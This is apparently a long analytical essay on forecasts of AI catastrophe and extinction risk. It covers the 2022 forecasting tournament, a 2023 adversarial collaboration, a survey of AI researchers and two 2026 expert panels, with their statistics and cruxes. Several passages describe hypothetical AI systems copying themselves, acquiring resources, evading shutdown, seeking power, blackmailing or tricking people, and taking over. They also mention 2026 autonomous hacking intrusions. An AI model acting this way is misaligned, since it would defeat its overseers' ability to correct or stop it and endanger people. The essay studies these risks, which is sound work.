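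The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about some risks but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid strike, at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate asteroid strikes from the geological record, but they have no comparable record for nuclear war or AI. On extinction by nuclear war, the specialists' median was about seven times the superforecasters', nearly the same ratio as for AI.

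The relative gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI was much smaller for later dates. For extinction by 2030, the specialists' median was 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% against 0.0001%). The ratio fell to about 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. Part of the dispute was therefore over how soon AI could become dangerous.

The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI was about five times more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Some participants doubted that AI would cause extinction, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Others replied that an AI system might only need to succeed once.

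The groups disagreed much less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. So superforecasters thought AI risk deserved more attention than it was getting, even though they gave extinction a low probability.

When the institute asked the public about extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was 2%, between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. The figure fell sharply when people saw a list of rare events and answered in odds, as it had for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "very unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

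By September 2024 the institute had not tested this on superforecasters or specialists. The effect on them would probably be smaller, but even a tenfold shift, a tiny fraction of the public's, would exceed the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100.

### Who the experts were

To find experts, the institute wrote to universities, companies and think tanks and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third helped settle disagreements. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the result was "a convenience sample" and that he would have preferred to start from a defined population, as AI Impacts does.

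About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement have worried about AI for years, so recruitment through personal networks may have raised the AI specialists' estimates. But the 42% is for experts in all fields, and attending a meetup doesn't mean sharing the movement's conclusions. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% is also below the 5% that AI Impacts found in 2023 when it asked a much larger sample about the next 100 years, although its question covered more outcomes.

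Selection could also have lowered the risk estimates. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. But three superforecasters told him they declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If many others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

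The most serious complaint is about the participants' expertise in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only a small fraction of the participants, but with about 30 AI specialists spread across the teams, many superforecasters can't have had long conversations with someone who built or studied advanced models.

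### Why so few people changed their minds

Between the first stage and the last, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Karger puts little weight even on this change. It passes the usual test of statistical significance, but that test treats each forecast as independent, and the forecasters had been talking to each other for months. Also, 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and a group's median can fall without anybody changing their mind if its most worried members leave. Karger doubts that the people who left would have changed their forecasts much if they had stayed.

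Participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments on a website. One said he had enjoyed changing his mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had about a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous. McCluskey complained that the organisers spread everyone's attention over 59 questions, whereas he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

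The quality of the arguments varied. Karger, who read along during the tournament, described one exchange in which an expert relied on Ord's book and a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust "one random philosopher". When someone doubted that AI could ever understand causes, McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that this person had several similar doubts, which they never discussed.

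In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why participants did not converge as perfectly rational people should have when sharing evidence. They argue that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they are unlikely to face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when they could be proved wrong, and that these participants overestimated how worried other people were.

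The same pattern would appear if the worried participants were right. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially and become dangerous in 2050 has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024, because exponential growth looks gradual at first. Karger made this point himself in the interview. The superforecasters were just as stubborn, so if confirmation bias explains the deadlock, it counts against both groups.

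If the format was the main obstacle, longer and more focused discussion should have helped. The institute tested this in a later project with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk.

### The first 38 outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers (the 172 presumably counts each date as a separate question). Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

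However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving trends or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend formula.

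Both groups expected much less progress in AI than there was. Three questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. MATH has problems from mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

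| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Participants had some warning about two of these tests. *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 review by a researcher who had commissioned earlier forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores, reports that the first set had already proved far too low by mid-2022, when the tournament was just beginning. Some teams mentioned that progress had been faster than predicted, but most participants still didn't raise their forecasts enough.

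The experts were clearly less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the four results are weaker evidence than they look, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all of them. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get overwhelming odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Counting the results as a single surprise gives odds closer to 3 to 1.

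In climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The specialists in the two fields were different people, but the pattern should make us hesitate before treating the AI result as proof of superior insight. The pattern may partly reflect a tendency to expect a lot from the field one works in.

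### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating its danger?

Many people concluded from the tournament that because superforecasters had underestimated AI, their low extinction forecasts must be too low as well. Scott Alexander considered a version of this argument in *The Extinction Tournament* in 2023. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament began. Raising the superforecasters' 2% forecast by the same factor would give 5%. But he doubted that they would change their forecasts, since most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and mainly disagreed about what would happen next. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not.

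The inference can be checked against the superforecasters' own numbers. Let $E$ be extinction from AI by 2100 and $A$ the arrival by 2070 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour. Then

$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

Someone who underestimates AI's abilities has probably set $P(A)$ too low. If AGI makes extinction more likely, correcting that raises $P(E)$, but not above $P(E \mid A)$, their estimate of the risk once AGI exists. The institute asked about this in a survey after the tournament. The first row below gives the respondents' original forecasts.

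| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The superforecasters' median more than quadrupled, to 1%, on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. They thought more capable AI would mean more risk, so if they underestimated progress, their own reasoning implies that their unconditional forecast was too low. But 1% is still only half of the specialists' unconditional forecast and a sixth of their forecast on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is about what AGI would do to us, and test scores in mathematics are very little evidence about that.

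The 1% ceiling may be too low. The question covered every arrival date up to 2070, and superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060. If AGI arrives much sooner, people will have less time to make it safe. The same superforecasters might well give a higher figure for that case, but the survey didn't include a question about it.

A forecaster can also be right about benchmarks and wrong about AI more broadly, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But someone who doubts that the tests measure what matters can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away.

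In a more direct test, the institute checked whether the participants who forecast the near future best were more or less worried about long-term risks than the rest. The correlations between short-range accuracy and forecasts of several such risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far provides little evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust.

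That is a reason not to dismiss either group, but it is not strong evidence that accuracy and worry are unrelated. Even if the comparison included all 169 participants, chance could easily produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link could have gone unnoticed. The accuracy scores also included questions on subjects such as carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and there is little reason to expect skill at those to show who understands AI. Karger had predicted an unclear result a year earlier, because the most and least worried participants had made similar short-range forecasts. Where the two groups agree about the next two years, the outcomes can't show which group is right about the next eighty.

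Other evidence doesn't give a general answer either. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, so expertise can help with long-range forecasts, but only on some questions. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that two of the groups with the best recent forecasting records, Metaculus and a team called Samotsvety, gave higher probabilities of AI disaster than the average superforecaster. That is a tiny sample, chosen after the fact, but it counts against the idea that good forecasters are always less worried about AI.

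The answer to a practical question can depend on which of the two groups one believes. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the tournament's forecasts to ask whether speeding up science is worth the added danger from engineered viruses. He calculated that the experts' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. With the experts' figures and a high enough value on the long-run future, one version of his model implied that science should not be sped up. With the superforecasters' figures, only an extremely high value on the future would lead to the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Karger advises being unsure of any conclusion that depends on which group one believes.

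The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. After AI's progress in mathematics and programming during 2026, the 1% already looks hard to defend. If Bostrom says yes, that would be more evidence that the experts better predicted how fast AI improves. The main dispute would then be over the superforecasters' answer to the conditional question, which was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200.

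## Studies of why the experts disagree

Participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for their failure to agree. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute removed most of the obstacles they had complained about. It recruited 22 people with sharply opposed views on AI, gave them eight weeks on that subject alone, and asked them to work out what evidence would bring their views closer. A joint project between opponents like this is called an adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025.

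### Eleven against eleven

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the 11 concerned participants, and the organisers found the rest among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the risk above 10%.

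Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below 1 million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live permanently under machine control would not count.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading on the case for worry, and most attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

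| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with the change. Three of the six said they lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived.

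Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the deadlock. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence on this point "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers had picked people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics had already stayed below 1% through months of argument in the tournament, and many of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living. Some participants also complained that the other side still didn't understand them.

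Stalemates are common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, whereas the participants in the AI project had no experiment to run.

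### Scoring a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that participants spent about an hour on.

For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their probability of an existential catastrophe if it did. The organisers could then calculate the forecast for the case where it didn't happen, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the original forecast.

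One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. These are the answers of two participants, under the pseudonyms that Rosenberg and colleagues gave them:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
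| Catastrophe by 2100, original forecast | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The first score, the value of information, measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. If $p$ is the original forecast and $q$ the new one, the size of a change is

$$D(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

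and the score is the average of $D$ over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. The organisers compared this with the score for a perfect oracle, which would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. For Yael, the METR question is worth 1.35% of the oracle. Some questions are worth nothing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a sceptic called Eve gives a 15% chance to a set of severe cyberattacks but puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether they happen or not.

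The second score, the value of discrimination, measures whether an answer would bring two people closer. Yael and Blake start 22.7 percentage points apart. If the evaluators do find these abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael's forecast rises much more than Blake's. If they don't, it shrinks to 19.2. The organisers combined the pair's chances for the crux using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%, so the expected gap is

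$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

That is a reduction of about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put it at 5.35%.

Even this small reduction depends on whose probabilities we use. Yael's own figures leave her forecast at 22.9% on average, since a possible rise balances a possible fall. It drops on average only if the crux is less likely than she thinks, which the organisers assume in their compromise figure of 22.2%.

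### How much the cruxes explained

One of the two versions of the METR question that participants answered was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Learning the answer would still remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. Nobody gave forecasts for several cruxes happening together, so a series of surprises might remove more of it.

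There is also a mathematical limit on how much sceptics can expect any crux to raise their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

The table shows five of the cruxes. Each figure is a separate group median, so the figures in a row needn't fit together exactly.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
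|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
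| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants would be much less worried if alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) became more optimistic, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change. Resolving that question would probably widen the gap between the groups. Participants presumably expected people they trusted to have good reasons for any change, rather than intending simply to copy them, and trusted the other side less.

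Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would learn nothing from whether American economic growth averages at least 4% a year or whether the US government requires testing before release. Participants disagreed about the implications of a longer-range question, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

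People also seem to be bad at predicting what would change their minds. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first. After about an hour's thought on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of political attention to AI.

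### The cruxes at the end of 2026

Most of these questions stay open until 2030, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appears to settle the mathematics question. For the answer to be yes, a panel must formally agree that AI supplied key pieces of the solution, which should not be difficult. The sceptics had thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned participants did, but neither group thought it had much to do with the risk.

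The intrusions of summer 2026 are more relevant. Autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking under the question about disabling a system, and at least some of the intrusions fit that description, though Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity tests at the time. But the answer is yes only if a developer also responds by trying to disable or destroy the system, and it is unclear whether stopping a test qualifies. The intrusions don't settle the METR question either. The ability to break into a company's servers is worrying, but an evaluator would have to conclude that models can also replicate, support themselves and evade shutdown. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at 1%, which looks much too low after 2026.

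Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers named in the second row. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. A takeover isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe as the study defined it, but his statement doesn't suggest that he has halved his estimate. The question could still resolve to yes because of the other four. If it resolves to no, the concerned participants' own answers imply that they should become more worried, while the sceptics' views would stay the same.

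### How long AI takes to become dangerous

As in the tournament, the groups mostly agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century and disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The concerned group's median date for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them said it would never happen.

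The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Self-driving cars had shown that the last few tasks can take far longer than the rest. An AI system that wanted control of the physical world would need good robots, which might take longer to develop than good reasoning. Companies and governments might also hold powerful AI back. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up its own development, and that a system without robots could pay, trick or blackmail people into acting for it.

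Evidence could help resolve at least part of this dispute. AI's progress in 2026 supports the concerned group's view that cognitive abilities would arrive quickly, but the sceptics had also expected those abilities this century. We would learn more from how quickly AI gains control over factories, money and infrastructure.

### The burden of proof

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that humans, who had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within a century. For the concerned group, the extraordinary claim was that humans would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent, given that many large mammals had died out on most continents after humans arrived.

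The sceptics often argued that many separate things would have to go wrong. If extinction needs six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is

$$0.5^6 \approx 1.6\%$$

But concerned participants argued that many separate things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Six such steps at 50% each would give *survival* a 1.6% chance. The calculation is the same for either outcome, so it doesn't show which one is the default. That depends on how likely an advanced AI system is to develop goals that conflict with human survival. The sceptics thought theory had shown only that this was possible, and wanted evidence of it from real systems.

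Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same beliefs, know each other's current probabilities and trust each other's rationality. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice, and in this study it was plainly false. The participants knew each other's probabilities, but they began with different ideas of what was normal and didn't much trust each other's reasoning.

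People can demand strong evidence before believing a disaster is likely, yet accept weaker evidence as a reason to prepare for it. Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Several sceptics seem to have agreed. One called a 1% risk high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity deserved the same policy response as a 25% chance. The gap between 0.12% and 20% is therefore a poor guide to how much these people would disagree about what to do.

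### Slower and less deadly disasters

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
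| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because the medians of separate answers needn't add up to the median of the total.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) described the similarity of the totals as a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. That is fair, provided readers remember that "catastrophe" may mean people living in misery rather than human extinction. The forecast also covers a thousand years, and nobody has shown that they can forecast even a hundred years ahead.

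The forecasts for the period before 2100 are more useful. Including less deadly outcomes raises the sceptics' forecast from 0.12% to 7.6%, so it depends heavily on how disaster is defined. But the definition doesn't explain the whole disagreement, and neither does the possibility that a few people would survive in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%.

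The main definition also leaves out outcomes that many people worry about more than extinction. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary commented that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome, and that the focus on extinction was confusing and possibly misleading. The definition also affected the forecast of a concerned participant, who lowered it after deciding that a takeover was more likely to leave people alive. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, classifies the premises behind such disputes as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Better forecasts could help with the factual and causal premises, but people who mean different things by "catastrophe" first need to agree on a definition.

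### Field's survey of AI experts

The sceptics in the 2023 project knew the arguments for AI risk well, but most AI researchers may not, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field invited 1,090 people by email to take a survey and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

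Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found that the answers tended to fall into two patterns. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted slower development.

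These correlations don't show that experts divide into two camps, because a smooth range of opinion from relaxed to alarmed would produce them too. Many people held a mixture of views. Of those who responded, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Another was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.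 Only 15% of those who knew this idea well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but the correlation between familiarity and scepticism is weaker than this implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring that shows that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

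Concern may also come first and lead people to learn the arguments, as it may have done among the AI Impacts respondents who had thought a lot about the subject. Worried people are more likely to work on AI safety, and Field's sample included roughly eight to ten safety researchers, who strongly rejected the idea that we can always turn AI off. Suppose eight of the 25 or so people who knew scalable oversight well were safety researchers, and none of them agreed with that idea. If the other 17 had agreed at the same 41% rate as people who didn't know the concept, the figure for the whole group would be

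$$\frac{17 \times 41\%}{25} \approx 28\%$$

The safety researchers alone could therefore account for about half of the fall from 41% to 15%. With so few people, the rest could easily be chance.

An experiment can separate the two explanations better than a correlation can. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages. Three warned about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning causes concern, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, or about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey.

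The sceptics in the 2023 project had far more exposure to the arguments, a median of 80 hours, and their median forecast rose by 0.02 percentage points, so ignorance can't be the main reason for their doubts. But they were a hand-picked group of determined sceptics, and a machine-learning researcher who has never encountered the arguments might react differently.

The familiarity questions may measure whom people know as much as what they understand. About half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, the main idea behind instrumental convergence, although most barely knew the term. The most concerned people were also slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A critic could argue from this that concern comes from not understanding how today's systems work, but that argument would be as weak as the argument that lack of concern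 comes from not knowing safety concepts.

Learning the arguments probably worries some researchers, and worry probably leads others to learn them, but neither study shows how many researchers are in each group. A university could find out by randomly offering places on a full AI safety course to some machine-learning students who hadn't asked for one, then comparing their views with the other students' a year later.

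## Two expert panels of 2026 with very different numbers

In 2026, two expert panels estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, the mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. On a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert estimated a 1% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progresses rapidly, and less than 0.1% if it progresses slowly. Most of the gap comes from the panels' different definitions of catastrophe.

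### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues wanted to find out which AI risks deserve attention first. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from an existing catalogue, ranging from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI that pursues its own goals. Each person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of work on AI governance and risk.

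The team defined experts as people who know about harms associated with AI, whereas AI Impacts selects people who publish AI research of any kind. The team's definition makes sense for a study that requires distinguishing 24 harms. But someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless is unlikely to have spent two years working on its harms, so the panel probably contained few such people.

The team invited 826 experts by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves, and the team has no completion rate for these groups. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

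The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, so all the answers predate the intrusions of summer 2026. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's ratings, each other's anonymous comments, and a language model's summaries of those comments. Of the participants, 214 (79%) took part in all three rounds, a much higher share than in the 2022 tournament, which lost half its experts.

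Participants estimated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret. The restriction kept out uninformed guesses, but people often choose a speciality because it worries them, which Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to the paper, the bank had no influence on the collection, analysis or reporting of the data, though two of its employees are among the 188 authors. A core team of five ran the study, and many of the other authors were panellists. The answers were anonymous, so nobody could gain much by exaggerating, but many of the people best qualified to criticise the paper are among its authors.

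### What counted as catastrophic

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable but less tangible harm.

The full scale covers ten kinds of harm. For democracy, the catastrophic level is "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and for privacy it is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. For infrastructure, the example is several countries without power, which would include the one-day blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

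Any one of these outcomes counts, so the 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. One participant may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic and another of a stock-market crash, and the published percentage doesn't separate them. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the ten definitions may not describe equally severe outcomes, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

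The financial threshold is probably the easiest to reach. The team first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because testers thought this was too low and some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss is now too large to be "severe" but too small to be "catastrophic".

Participants also seem to have disagreed about whether $100 billion meant a single disaster or a running total. Two of the written comments that Saeri and colleagues selected, one on discrimination and one on false information, use a limit of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. The participant who commented on false information wrote that scams already cost the world far more than $20 billion a year, and doubted that anyone could keep the cost of AI misinformation "below $100B in 5 years".

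If the threshold is a running total, reaching it would not be extraordinary. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion, though AI is responsible for only part of it. Another Delphi participant asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Someone who added up all the harm over five years could report a high chance of catastrophe while expecting little to change.

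### The results

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. Most of the forecasts assume "business as usual", meaning that companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new safeguards aimed at AI. The forecasts in the last column assume "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic efforts |
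|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons, hack computers or copy itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems.

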